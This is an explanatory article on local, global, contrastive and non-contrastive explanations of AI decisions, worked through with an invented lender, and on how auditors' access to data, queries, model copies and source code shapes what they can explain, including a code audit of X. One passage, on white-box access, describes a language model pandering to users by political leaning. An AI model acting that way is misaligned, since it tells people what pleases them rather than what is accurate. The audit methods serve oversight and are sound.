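# Global, local, contrastive and non-contrastive explanations of AI systems, and their use in audits

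## The four kinds of explanation

An explanation of an AI system is an account of what influences the system's outputs. Lenders, employers and public agencies use such systems to sort applications. The applicant, the engineer who built the system and the official who must judge whether it obeys the law often want to know the reason for a decision, but they rarely want the same account. A global explanation covers how the system behaves across all its cases, or across a stated population, while a local explanation covers one output for one input. Explanations also differ in whether they name an alternative. A non-contrastive explanation answers "Why did the lender refuse the loan?", while a contrastive one answers "Why did the lender refuse the loan rather than grant it?" Combining the two distinctions gives four kinds of explanation.

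### Models, features and a small lender

In machine learning, a model is a function that takes a list of input values and returns an output. Each input variable, such as income or age, is called a feature. Burkart and Huber (2020), in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, write this as h(x) = y, where x is the list of feature values and y is the prediction, either a category (approve or refuse) or a number (a credit score). A learning algorithm searches for a function that makes few errors on past cases. Once training ends, the model can make predictions for new cases without the algorithm.

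Take an invented lender whose model has three features:

score = 2 × income − 3 × debt − 2 × zone

Income and debt are in units of 10,000 euros. Zone equals 1 if the applicant's postcode is on the lender's list and 0 otherwise. The lender approves anyone who scores 3 or more. Alice earns 40,000 euros, owes 15,000 and lives in a listed postcode, so her score is 8 − 4.5 − 2 = 1.5 and the lender refuses her.

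Real credit models can have many more features and no formula that fits on one line. People call such models black boxes, but the term has two meanings. Burkart and Huber use it for models too complicated for a person to follow, such as neural networks, whose outputs depend on an enormous number of internal weights. *Data Patching* (2026) describes a black-box audit as one in which the auditors cannot access the source code and study inputs and outputs instead. Alice's lender has a rule that anyone could follow, but it is a black box to Alice in the second sense because she has never seen it. A neural network is a black box in the first sense even to an engineer who has all its weights.

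Developers can avoid the complexity by building a model that people can read from the start, such as a small decision tree (a chain of yes-or-no questions). Burkart and Huber call this ante-hoc interpretability. A post-hoc explanation comes after the system is built and doesn't change it. One common technique is to train a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the system's outputs, and read that instead. Fidelity is how closely the surrogate, or any other explanation, matches what the system does. Bell, Nov and Stoyanovich (2022) point out in *Think About the Stakeholders First!* that many post-hoc methods yield only approximations and that an adversary may be able to manipulate the result.

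### What an audit is, and what it leaves alone

*AI auditing* (2024) defines an audit as an independent assessment of an identified target against stated expectations, with accountability as the goal. For the lender, the target would be the approval system, and one expectation might be that two applicants with the same income and debt get the same answer wherever they live. Accountability means that a bad finding has consequences for the lender. The auditors can be the lender's employees if they are separate enough from the team that built the system. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), which examines audits of software for interpreting DNA evidence, warns that a poor audit can do harm by lending credibility to a system that does not work.

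In many audits of algorithms, researchers feed new inputs to the algorithm and review the outputs. Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan (2020), in *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI*, note that this requires no knowledge of the algorithm's design. *Data Patching* traces the approach to civil-rights studies of housing and employment, where researchers could send out matched applicants who differed in race and compare the replies. An auditor of the lender could do much the same by submitting Alice's application twice, once with her own postcode and once with an unlisted one. The first copy scores 1.5 and the second 3.5, so the lender refuses the first and approves the second.

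Some auditors see far more than inputs and outputs. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, describe a range of access from a model's outputs alone to its internal activations. They cite laws in New York City, California and the EU as signs of a move towards compulsory audits and related assessments.

An auditor who must leave the system unmodified cannot retrain it, add instruments to it or replace it with a readable model, even though some researchers, as Bell and colleagues report, doubt that black boxes belong in settings such as clinics. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) uses "auditability" for the design features and processes that make auditing possible. A log of the feature values behind every decision would be one example, but the auditor can use one only if the lender has already built it.

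She can still submit test applications and record the answers, read whatever code, documents and records the company lets her see, and train surrogate models on her own computer. Even a partial view of the code can support an audit. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) examined the social media platform from outside the company, with only some of its codebase available.

The restriction is needed because the findings have to be about the system that refused Alice. A retrained model is a different system, and an explanation of it might not hold for her refusal. (*Data Patching* raises a related difficulty, that an audit's findings may stop applying when the operator updates the system.) The restriction does not settle every case. If the lender retrained its model every month on incoming applications, the auditor's test cases would become training data for the next version unless someone filtered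 them out.

### Scope: one applicant, some applicants, everyone

The split between local and global explanations is standard. The ISO/IEC specification on explainability (2025) and *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), a report from CERRE, a Brussels regulation think tank, both sort techniques by it. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines the split more exactly. It treats an explanation as a simple model that approximates the system f well over some region of the possible inputs. The explanation is global if the region is X_rel, the set of all inputs relevant to the task. It is local at an input x* if the region is a ball around x*, the set of inputs within some distance r of it.

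Both regions involve a choice, and the choice can change the answer. Suppose the lender did business only in listed postcodes. Then "It approves anyone for whom 2 × income − 3 × debt reaches 5" would be a perfectly accurate global explanation, even though it doesn't mention postcodes. Something similar can happen around a single case. If we measure straight-line distance between applicants in the lender's own units, a change of zone moves an applicant by 1, so a ball of radius 0.5 around Alice contains only people in listed postcodes. A surrogate fitted inside that ball could not detect any effect of postcode, even though a different postcode alone would have got Alice her loan.

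Because the definition works for any region, it also covers explanations of a subgroup, which lie between local and global. For example, an explanation of how the lender treats people in listed postcodes could be that someone there with no debt needs an income of 25,000 euros, while the same person elsewhere needs 15,000. Bell and colleagues mention another way to explain a subgroup, which is to produce a local explanation for each member and aggregate them. Subgroups matter to auditors because a complaint of discrimination is usually about how a system treats a group.

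A local explanation cannot substitute for a global one. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, argue that an explanation of one decision describes only the segment of the model near that decision, and is no evidence that the model as a whole is acceptable. They also describe a trade-off among how simple an approximation is, how much insight it gives and how large a domain it is valid for, so widening the region means losing some simplicity or insight. The lender avoids this trade-off only because its whole rule is already short.

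### Contrast: with or without an alternative

A non-contrastive explanation of Alice's refusal can list what went into her score. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (2025) notes that some researchers call explanations based on the given input's features "factual" or "evidence-based". A contrastive explanation answers the question "why A and not B?" The outcome that occurred, A, is the fact, and the alternative, B, is the foil. For Alice, the fact is refusal and the natural foil is approval.

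The applicant fell 1.5 points short of approval. An extra 7,500 euros of income or 5,000 euros less debt would have closed the gap, and an unlisted postcode would have more than closed it. Each of these is a counterfactual, a changed input that would have received a different output, and each supports a true answer to "why refusal rather than approval?" Combinations of smaller changes would give countless others. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* treats this as a basic difficulty for contrastive explanation, which needs some basis for counting one counterfactual as a better explanation than another. Mittelstadt and colleagues still favour contrastive explanations, based on research in philosophy and the social sciences about how people ask and answer why-questions.

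### Two independent distinctions

Scope settles which cases an explanation covers. Contrast settles whether it names a foil. Neither choice fixes the other, and the lender supplies a true sentence for every combination:

| | Non-contrastive | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|
| **Local** | Alice scored 1.5, below the pass mark of 3, because her income added 8 points, her debt took off 4.5 and her postcode took off 2. | The lender refused Alice rather than approving her because she lives in a listed postcode; at an unlisted address she would have scored 3.5. |
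| **Global** | The lender adds 2 points for every 10,000 euros of income, takes off 3 for every 10,000 euros of debt and 2 for a listed postcode, and approves scores of 3 or more. | Among applicants for whom 2 × income − 3 × debt is at least 3 but below 5, the lender refuses some rather than approving them because of their postcode alone. |

Alice's own figure for 2 × income − 3 × debt is 3.5, which puts her inside the band in the last sentence.

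Computer scientists who study explanations formally distinguish the same four kinds. In *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) pair local and global with "abductive" and "contrastive". A local abductive explanation, also called a sufficient reason, is a set of features that, if held fixed, keeps the output the same however the other features change. A local contrastive explanation is a set of features that can be altered to change the output while the others stay fixed. Alice's postcode alone is such a set. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) also defines local and global versions of both sufficient and contrastive reasons.

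Researchers agree least on what a global contrastive explanation is. Ordyniak and colleagues define it as a pattern of feature values that rules out an outcome for every input that fits the pattern. In a system with only two outcomes, a pattern that rules out refusal also guarantees approval, so the contrast adds little. *Why this and not that?* (2025) holds that ordinary contrastive explanations are inherently about the actual case and that a global kind needs its own definition. It defines the global kind as a description of the differences between two classifiers. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) report that most methods for finding counterfactuals are local and that they found no earlier systematic study of global ones. An auditor can still reasonably ask the global contrastive question about the lender, but will find fewer ready-made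 methods for answering it.

### Who asks for which

Applicants mostly want local explanations. Mittelstadt and colleagues give "What could I do differently to get a favourable outcome next time?" as a typical question, which already contains a foil. The applicant wants recourse, a change she could make to obtain a better decision, so some true contrastive explanations are fairly useless to her. For example, Alice can perhaps pay off 5,000 euros of debt, but she is unlikely to move house to get a loan.

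The law gives applicants a mixture of these kinds of explanation. In the United States, Bell and colleagues explain, a creditor who denies a loan must state a specific reason from a standard list, such as "Too many recently opened accounts with balances". This explanation is local and non-contrastive. European law goes somewhat further. The EU Court of Justice's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises a case in which an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month on the basis of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she must be able to understand which of her data were used in the assessment and how. It added that it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result, which is a contrastive explanation. Providing the algorithm alone would not be enough, so Alice's lender could not meet its duty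 by sending her the formula.

Article 18 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) has since given consumers a more specific right to a clear explanation of an automated creditworthiness assessment, including the logic involved. The directive applies from 20 November 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Consumer credits* (2023).

Developers ask whether the system works as intended, which usually calls for a global non-contrastive explanation. They turn to local explanations when a particular output looks wrong. Regulators also tend to want global explanations. According to Bell and colleagues' survey, one EU regulation requires online stores and search engines to disclose the parameters behind their rankings, which is a global non-contrastive explanation. New York City requires yearly bias audits of hiring tools, and a regulator who suspects bias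 has reason to ask for a global contrastive explanation of what separates the people the system rejects from similar people it accepts. Credit scoring is likely to attract similar scrutiny in Europe, since the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives it as an example of a high-risk use. Bell and colleagues observe that auditors may want to inspect a model globally and look at local cases too.

Explanations can reach these groups unevenly, as in a Portuguese system that Bell and colleagues describe. The national employment agency scores unemployed people by their risk of staying out of work for a year or more. Job counsellors saw local explanations, which listed the main factors that pushed each person's score up or down. Policy officials received a bias audit of the whole algorithm. The developers prepared no explanations for the unemployed people themselves, some of whom might have wanted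 to contest a low risk score that kept them from better help. The explanations made the counsellors more confident in their decisions but made those decisions somewhat worse.

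## Stating the question: scope, fact and foil

Complaints about automated decisions tend to be vague. If one of Alice's neighbours asks why the lender keeps turning people down, a true reply could be about Alice, the street or the lender's entire business. An auditor can make the question answerable by specifying its scope, its fact and, if she needs one, its foil. The scope might be everyone in a listed postcode whom the lender turned down last year, and the fact would be their refusal. The foil could be the approval of those same people, or of people elsewhere with the same incomes and debts. She can leave out the foil if she only wants to know everything that went into the scores.

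### What a why-question leaves unstated

Much of the thinking about foils comes from philosophy of science. In *The Scientific Image*, Bas van Fraassen (1980) discusses the question "Why did Adam eat the apple?" Hunger is a good answer if the alternative was to hand the apple back to Eve, but a poor one if the alternative was to eat some other fruit. Van Fraassen calls the set of alternatives the contrast class. People seldom state it, because the context usually makes it obvious.

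In his theory, a why-question consists of a topic (the fact), a contrast class and a "relevance relation", which specifies the sort of reason the questioner wants. A father who asks his son why the porch light is on probably wants to hear that they are expecting company, and would find "because the switch is closed" impudent. If the two of them are rewiring the house, he may want to hear about the switch. Similarly, "Why does a listed postcode take off two points?" could be a request for the training data behind the number or for a manager's reason for letting the system use postcodes. An auditor can find out by experiment which features change an output, but she would need documents or an interview to learn the manager's reason.

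Anyone who answers a contrastive question accepts its assumptions. Explaining why a lender refused Alice rather than her neighbour means assuming that the lender refused Alice and did not refuse the neighbour. An auditor can check this in the records first, because if the lender refused both, there is no difference to explain.

Some philosophers think this account relies too much on context. Kitcher and Wesley Salmon object that van Fraassen risks an "anything goes" theory, in which the right context could make any fact an explanation. They argue that if he adds constraints to prevent this, he has to admit something he denies, that explanatory power is an objective merit of a theory beyond its fit with the observations. The objection matters less to someone auditing a model, because once she has chosen the foil, she can test whether a feature makes a difference to the output.

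### Alice, Bob and Carol

In *Making a Difference*, Peter Lipton argues that a contrastive explanation must cite a cause that made the difference between the case where the event happened and the case where it did not. This is usually a cause present in the first case with no counterpart in the second. For example, Smith's untreated syphilis explains why he rather than Jones developed paresis, a late complication of the disease, provided Jones did not have untreated syphilis too. Which cause to cite depends on the contrast. A farmer may blame a famine in India on drought, while an official at the World Health Organization blames the government for not storing food. Both can be right, because the drought explains why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, and the lack of reserves explains why India had one rather than other countries.

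Two more applicants illustrate this. The lender's formula is 2 × income − 3 × debt − 2 × zone, and the pass mark is 3.

| | Income | Debt | Zone | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 4 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | Refused |
| Bob | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Approved |
| Carol | 4 | 1.5 | 0 | 3.5 | Approved |

Bob has the same income as Alice and also lives in a listed postcode, so her extra 5,000 euros of debt explains why the lender refused her and approved him. Carol has the same income and debt as Alice, so only the postcode can explain why the lender refused Alice and approved Carol.

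Both explanations are true, but they would lead an auditor to very different conclusions. Comparing Alice with Bob suggests that she was refused a loan because she asked for slightly too much. The comparison with Carol suggests that she was refused because of where she lives, which could be evidence of unlawful discrimination if the listed postcodes are mostly home to one ethnic group. A comparison between two people in listed postcodes can't reveal this, because they don't differ in whether their postcode is listed.

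The philosopher David Lewis had proposed a slightly different rule, that we should cite a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil, had the foil occurred. Lipton shows that this rule admits too many causes. Alice's debt helped cause her refusal, and *her* debt would not have caused the lender to refuse Carol, so under Lewis's rule it explains why the lender refused Alice rather than Carol, even though Carol owes exactly the same amount.

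Lipton leaves open what to say when two cases differ in several ways, as real applicants usually do. Suppose the auditor compares Alice with an approved applicant who earns 50,000 euros, owes 15,000 and lives in an unlisted postcode. Either the higher income or the different postcode alone would have raised Alice's score to 3.5, enough for approval. The lender could truthfully cite the income and omit the postcode. An auditor who suspects a particular feature therefore does better to find a pair of applicants who differ only in that feature, or to create one with test applications.

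### Miller's two kinds of contrast

Tim Miller, a computer scientist, brought this literature into AI with *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He argues that AI researchers should build on this work instead of relying on their own intuitions, because the experts who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what will help a lay user. One of his main findings is that people ask why one thing happened instead of another. They also expect to hear only one or two of the causes.

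This is a good argument about what to tell Alice, but a weaker one about what an auditor should find out. Miller limits his survey to "everyday" explanations of particular facts. Ordinary people are often satisfied with one or two causes, but someone who has to certify a whole system may need causes that they would leave out.

Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, turns Lipton's rule into formal definitions. He uses structural causal models, in which equations fix the value of each variable from the values of others. A situation, (M, u), is a model M together with the outside conditions u that determine its inputs. He then separates two questions:

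- Why did the fact φ occur in (M, u) rather than the foil ψ? Here ψ is hypothetical, an alternative outcome in the same case.
- Why did φ occur in (M, u) but ψ in (M′, u′)? Here both outcomes really happened, in different cases.

The answer to either kind of contrastive question is a pair, ⟨X = x, X = y⟩, where X is a set of variables. The values x must be at least part of a cause of the fact, and the values y at least part of a cause of the other outcome, either in a hypothetical version of the same case or in the second real case. Each variable must have different values in the two halves, which is Lipton's requirement of a difference. X must also be as large as these conditions allow. In Miller's example, a program labels a picture as a bee rather than a fly because the animal has a stinger and four wings, whereas a fly would have no stinger and two wings. The animal's six legs also help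 make it a bee, but the explanation omits them because flies have six legs too.

"Cause" here means a cause of the program's output. An animal's genes make it a spider, as Miller points out, but its number of legs can still cause a program to label it as one. Similarly, Alice's postcode can cause the program to refuse her application, whether or not it is related to her ability to repay.

If we consider only Alice, the question "Why refusal rather than approval?" has countless correct answers, including ⟨zone = 1, zone = 0⟩ and ⟨debt = 1.5, debt = 1⟩. If we compare her with Bob, only the debt pair remains, and if we compare her with Carol, only the zone pair does. A real comparison case determines which answer to give, but someone still has to choose that case.

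Miller also proves that if a pair contains all the relevant differences between two cases, exchanging the values exchanges the outcomes. An auditor could use this result as a check. Alice would score 3 and get her loan with Bob's debt, and Bob would score 1.5 and lose his with Alice's debt. Lipton remarks that we would ideally compare Smith with himself in a world where he stayed healthy, and that we study Jones because we can't observe such a world. An auditor who can submit test applications can come closer to this ideal by resubmitting Alice's application with a single value changed.

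An auditor can also compare real decisions by two versions of one system, M and M′, and ask why the lender refused Alice in March but approved an identical application after an update in June. Or she could ask why two very different applicants got the same result. Miller cites a study in which some intensive-care clinicians wanted to see past patients with similar symptoms but not necessarily the same diagnosis, and he knew of no AI method designed for such questions.

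### Contrastive is not the same as counterfactual

Many researchers use "contrastive" and "counterfactual" interchangeably. *Why This, Not That?* (Varasteh, Bogina and colleagues, 2026) describes the established meaning of "contrastive explanation" in AI as a counterfactual explanation of a classification. *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents* (Winikoff, 2026) distinguishes the two. A contrastive question is about something the system did, with reference to an alternative, such as "Why did the lender refuse Alice rather than approve her?" A counterfactual question is a hypothetical about something that didn't happen, such as "What would the lender have done if Alice had owed 10,000 euros?"

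The two questions are closely connected, because the answer to the second (it would have approved her) is good evidence for an answer to the first. But a counterfactual by itself is only a changed input and its output. To turn it into a contrastive explanation, someone has to compare it with the actual case and state the difference. Miller complains that most methods for answering "why not?" questions omit this step. He concedes that it may be algorithmically trivial, but thinks it is crucial for helping people understand a decision.

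One can also answer a contrastive question without searching for a changed input. Winikoff's method does this for software agents that choose actions based on beliefs, goals and preferences. In his example, an agent fetches its own staff card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. A full explanation of why it fetched its own card has six parts, including that Ann, whose office also has coffee, was out. If the question is why it fetched its own card rather than a colleague's, the method keeps only the two parts that bear on that choice: the agent had its own card, and it prefers using its own to using someone else's. In tests on 1,000 randomly generated agent designs, full explanations grew to 25 parts, but the median contrastive explanation stopped growing once the full one passed about ten parts.

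An applicant would probably welcome such a filter. It is riskier for an auditor because it removes whatever the fact and the foil have in common, which for Alice and Bob includes the postcode.

### Do contrastive questions reduce to ordinary ones?

Some philosophers have argued that foils are unnecessary. According to Miller, David-Hillel Ruben (1987) defined a contrastive explanation as a conjunction of the histories of the two events. A year later, Dennis Temple argued that "Why P rather than Q?" just means "Why P and not Q?" If he is right, an auditor could collect ordinary explanations of why Alice was refused and why Bob was approved, and would not need a separate contrastive explanation.

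*Explanation and determination* (Gijsbers, 2011) defends Lipton's reply that we can often answer the contrastive question when we can't answer the ordinary one. Lipton's preference for contemporary plays explains why he went to see *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but not why he went to see *Jumpers*, because it leaves out why he went to the theatre at all. Carroll, another defender of the reduction, insists that the preference explains both. Gijsbers finds this hard to believe, because someone who hates contemporary plays but loathes older ones also prefers contemporary plays, and that preference would be a bizarre explanation of why he was at *Jumpers*. For Gijsbers, the words "rather than *Candide*" allow the person answering to assume that Lipton went to one play or the other, while the ordinary question doesn't allow that assumption.

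This seems right about plays, but it helps less with Alice's loan refusal. Her lender can only approve or refuse, so refusing her is the same as not approving her, and the words "rather than approving her" rule nothing out. They mainly show that she wants to hear what would have had to be different for her to be approved. The foil would matter more if the lender could also offer smaller loans, because "Why did you refuse me rather than lend me less?" and "Why did you refuse me rather than lend me the full amount?" might then have different answers.

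When a question compares two people, Gijsbers partly agrees with the reductionists. He thinks the answer consists of two explanations that apply the same generalisation. The lender's formula gives Alice 1.5 and Bob 3, and together the two calculations account for both outcomes. But income, debt and postcode appear in both calculations, and the auditor still has to pick out the one that differs. So even if the reduction is philosophically correct, she needs the contrastive question to know what to look for.

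### Why one item ranks above another

Search engines, recruitment tools and recommender systems often rank items or people instead of accepting or rejecting them. The fact to explain is then that the system placed A above B, and the natural foil is the reverse order.

Asking why one applicant ranks above another can reveal something that asking about approval does not. The lender approved both Bob and Carol, so there is no refusal to explain. But if it has money for only one more loan and gives it to the applicant with the higher score, Carol gets it by 3.5 points to 3, although she earns the same as Bob and owes more. Her debt lowers her score by 1.5 points relative to his, and his postcode lowers his by 2. If both lived in unlisted postcodes, Bob would rank first by 5 points to 3.5. The postcode therefore explains why Carol ranks above Bob.

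Varasteh and colleagues explain why a recommender system ranked one item above another by finding items in the user's history whose removal would reverse the order. In one example, the system ranks *Alien* above *Braveheart* for a made-up user, but it would rank *Braveheart* higher if *Halloween*, *Forbidden Planet* and *Brazil* were removed from the user's history.

To find such sets, the researchers train a second model that scores each item in the history by how much it favours A over B. They then delete the highest-scoring items, a tenth of the history at a time, and rerun the unchanged recommender until the order flips. Across three datasets and two recommenders, their best version found a reversal for 77% to 92% of users. It also did better than an explainer trained on single recommendations. On film ratings with one of the recommenders, their version succeeded for 92% of users and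 deleted 21 films on average, while the single-item explainer succeeded for 82% and deleted 30.

A list of 21 films is rather long for an explanation, and the search can miss shorter lists because it only deletes items in the order of their scores. Popular items are another problem, because learning that the order would change if she had never seen *Titanic* may mean little to a user. When the researchers trained their explainer without the most popular 15% of items, its success rate on a music dataset fell from 87.3% to 24% with one recommender. Some pairs may have no reversal. A system trained on the tastes of a general American audience might place *Barbie* above the Iranian film *A Taste of Cherry* whatever the user had watched. In such cases the researchers suggest giving a general explanation instead, which replaces a local question with a global one.

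### Common errors

The most common mistake is to leave the foil unstated. Miller retells the story of a journalist who asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks. Sutton supposedly replied that banks were where the money was. This explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the journalist presumably wanted to know why he robbed anything. Hilton (1991) points out that the same words can express different causal questions if the implied contrast changes. If Alice's letter gives her debt as the reason for refusal, the statement is true with Bob as the foil and false with Carol, and she can't tell which the lender had in mind. When the questioner hasn't named a foil, Winikoff's method keeps every factor that matters for at least one possible foil. This makes the answer longer, but it doesn't leave out factors by choosing a convenient foil. Winikoff suspects that participants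 in one of his experiments preferred the full explanation because the foil wasn't the one they expected.

Letting the audited company choose the foil is worse. The lender could compare every refused applicant with an approved one from the same postcode, so it would never have to mention postcodes. A rule that sounds neutral can have the same effect. Suppose the lender promises to use the most similar approved applicant. In its own units, Bob is 0.5 away from Alice and Carol is 1 away, so it picks Bob. If it measured debt in thousands of euros, Bob would be 5 away and it would pick Carol. The auditor should take the foil from the standard she is auditing against. If the standard is that people with equal incomes and debts get equal answers wherever they live, she has to compare Alice with someone like Carol.

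People also confuse the scope of a question with the scope of its answer. A global statistic may fail to explain a single case. Sober argues that a probabilistic hypothesis can't explain why one outcome occurred rather than another if it makes the first no more probable than the second. If the lender refuses 40% of applicants from listed postcodes, that figure can't explain why it refused Alice rather than approving her, since approval was more likely.

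Mittelstadt and colleagues warn against the reverse mistake, giving a local answer to a global question. This mistake is more dangerous for an auditor. If asked whether postcodes affect its decisions, the lender could cite one applicant with an income of 40,000 euros and no debt, whom it would approve at any postcode, and another with an income of 10,000 euros and a debt of 10,000 euros, whom it would refuse at any postcode. The postcode really made no difference in either case. Alice and Carol are enough to refute the claim that postcodes never make a difference, but one pair can't establish how many other people have lost a loan in the same way.

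## Establishing what the auditor can see

The auditor of Alice's lender could answer some questions from a spreadsheet of last year's decisions, but for others she would have to submit test applications or read the formula. She should find out early what the company will let her see, because her access determines which of the four kinds of explanation she can produce and how sure she can be of them.

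### Six kinds of access

The most limited kind of access is a set of recorded outputs. Suppose the lender hands over last year's applications with the decision on each. If the file includes Alice and Carol, who differ only in postcode and received different decisions, the auditor has a local contrastive explanation without running a test. But she can't create a pair that the file lacks. If the lender left out the postcodes, Alice and Carol would look identical, and the auditor could tell only that something missing from the file led to the different decisions. She could also train a surrogate on the file, but it would be unreliable for the kinds of people who rarely applied.

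Query access lets the auditor submit inputs of her choice. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call this black-box access. It suits local contrastive explanations, because she can resubmit Alice's application with one value changed. It is worse for claims about every possible input, such as the claim that an income of 10,000 euros is a sufficient reason for this lender to refuse. The auditor could submit a thousand applications with that income and various debts and postcodes, and a thousand refusals would still not prove the claim. With the formula, she could prove it in one line, because the score at that income is 2 − 3 × debt − 2 × zone, which never exceeds 2.

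Some companies attach their own explanation to each output. These explanations are usually local and non-contrastive, and they can be wrong. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of TikTok accounts that had never left a comment. TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed them.

With a copy of the model, an auditor can run as many tests as she likes without the company seeing them. She can also examine the model's weights and compute its gradients, which measure how much a tiny change in each input would affect the output. Casper and colleagues call this white-box access. It makes all four kinds of explanation possible in principle, although some may take too much computing for a large model. But the copy leaves out the rest of the system, so if the lender rejects some applications before they reach the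 model, the auditor will not find the reason by examining it.

Source code may show those earlier steps, but it often lacks the numbers they use. The lender's code might contain the line "score = a × income − b × debt − c × zone" and load a, b and c from a separate file. The auditor would then know that postcodes can affect the score, but not whether they have ever led the lender to refuse a loan.

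She can learn from internal documents and staff why the lender listed certain postcodes. Casper and colleagues call access to these, and to source code and training data, "outside-the-box" access. They point out that such information also helps auditors design tests. For instance, if the people who supplied the training data were an unrepresentative group, an auditor has a good idea which biases to look for.

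| Access | Local non-contrastive | Local contrastive | Global non-contrastive | Global contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded inputs and outputs | Only through a surrogate | Only if the file holds a matching case | Patterns among past cases | Different outcomes for similar groups |
| Query access | Estimates | Yes, by changing one feature | Estimates from a sample | Estimates from matched test cases |
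| Company's explanations | Yes, on trust | If the company names a foil | If the company describes its general rules | Rarely |
| Copy of the model | Yes | Yes | Yes, if computing allows | Yes, if computing allows |
| Source code | If it includes the values in use | If it includes the values in use | Which mechanisms exist, but often not how strong they are | What changed between two versions |
| Documents and staff | Case notes, if any | Case notes, if any | What the designers intended | Why they chose one rule over another |

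### The case against relying on queries

Casper and colleagues argue that query access alone is not enough for a rigorous audit. A system has too many possible inputs to try them all, so auditors must guess which ones matter, and they tend to miss unusual failures. A finite number of queries can show that a failure exists, but can't show that none exists without further assumptions. If the lender reveals scores and its auditor assumes that each feature adds or subtracts a fixed amount per unit, four test applications are enough to recover the whole formula. But those four applications could easily miss a special rule for people with debts above 80,000 euros.

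Casper and colleagues warn that developers who know which cases auditors will test can adjust the outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. Alice's lender could do this by ignoring postcodes whenever it recognised a test application.

They also say that explanation methods based only on queries are often misleading, because they can fail to identify which features cause an output. This objection seems stronger against some methods than others. If a system always gives the same answer to the same input, and Alice's refusal becomes an approval when the auditor changes only her postcode, then the postcode made the difference to that output. The risk of error is greater when an auditor fits a surrogate model to many of the system's answers and infers causes from the surrogate.

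Casper and colleagues illustrate what white-box access adds with the example of sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to pander to its user. An auditor with query access can collect conversations in which the model did not pander to conservatives or liberals. With access to the model's internal activations, she could also check whether they encode which kind of user is speaking. If no classifier could tell conservatives from liberals using the activations, that would be stronger evidence that the model does not pander to them than any number of conversations. In practice, she could report only that the classifiers she tried had failed, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods for reading activations are imperfect.

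Companies have resisted giving this much access. While lobbying on the draft AI Act in 2021, Google told the EU that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance, such as testing inputs and outputs, than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. They take the risk of leaks more seriously, and suggest that auditors could run analyses on the company's servers without being able to copy the weights, or work on site as nuclear inspectors do.

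### Reading X's code from the timeline backwards

X, formerly Twitter, is a good test of how much source code helps an auditor. It published a large part of its recommender system in 2023, when its owner, Elon Musk, said that anyone interested would be able to work out "with reasonable accuracy" what the platform would probably show users. *A Code-Level Audit of X*, by Bekavac and Mayer (2026), examines the code after a major update in September 2025.

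The release contains about 615,000 lines of code spread over dozens of services. Bekavac and Mayer did not try to read it all. They began with the timeline that users see and traced each decision back to whatever produced it, a procedure they call a backwards walk:

1. List the components that X's public statements describe as live or recently changed.
2. Start at the code that assembles the timeline and follow its connections to each of those components.
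3. Set aside any component that the current pipeline never reaches.
4. Trace every signal that a component uses until its source turns up in the release or the trail leaves the release.
5. Grade each component by how much an outsider can inspect, and record each point where the trail ends.

The third step prevented some mistakes. X had left parts of its 2023 system in the repository, including 36 references to settings that the release no longer defines. The current system doesn't use these settings, but an auditor could mistake their absence for missing evidence about it.

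For the last step, Bekavac and Mayer sorted components into four classes:

| Class | What the auditor can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I. Fully inspectable | The logic and its values | A filter that drops posts more than 48 hours old |
| II. Parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the values in use | A factor that lowers the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow |
| III. Interface only | That the code calls something, and what comes back | The component that attaches labels from Grok, X's large language model |
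| IV. Opaque | A name | The internal table of "evergreen" posts, which get extra routes to users |

An auditor can explain a Class I decision completely. For example, the auditor can take a local contrastive explanation straight from the code: the filter removed a post because it was 50 hours old, and the post would have passed that filter three hours earlier.

Most of the journey to the timeline is harder to explain. Bekavac and Mayer followed a reply by an author with a paid blue checkmark, as X would score it for someone who does not follow that author. One of about 35 sources retrieves the reply. After the age filter, outside services attach further information, including the author's checkmark. A model called Navi then predicts the probability of 15 kinds of engagement, such as a like or a reply. The code multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

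score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₅p₁₅

Here p₁ to p₁₅ are the predicted probabilities and w₁ to w₁₅ are the weights. The system also multiplies the score by two factors, each 0.75 by default, one because the post is a reply and the other because the viewer doesn't follow its author. Together they reduce the score to 0.5625 of its original value. More filters may remove the post before the system mixes the remaining posts with advertisements and other material.

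### Why the code did not explain the ranking

The release does not include Navi or the weights in use. The published code sets every weight to zero by default, so every post would score zero with those values.

Changing the weights can reverse a ranking, as an invented example shows. Suppose Navi predicts that post A has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, and that post B has a 5% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply. If likes and replies count equally, A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.08, so A ranks first. In 2023 a blogger named Messing, whom Bekavac and Mayer cite, found documentation in which a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. With those weights, B ranks first, with 0.86 to A's 0.37. The published formula is the same in both cases, so an auditor who has only the formula can't tell which post will rank first or why.

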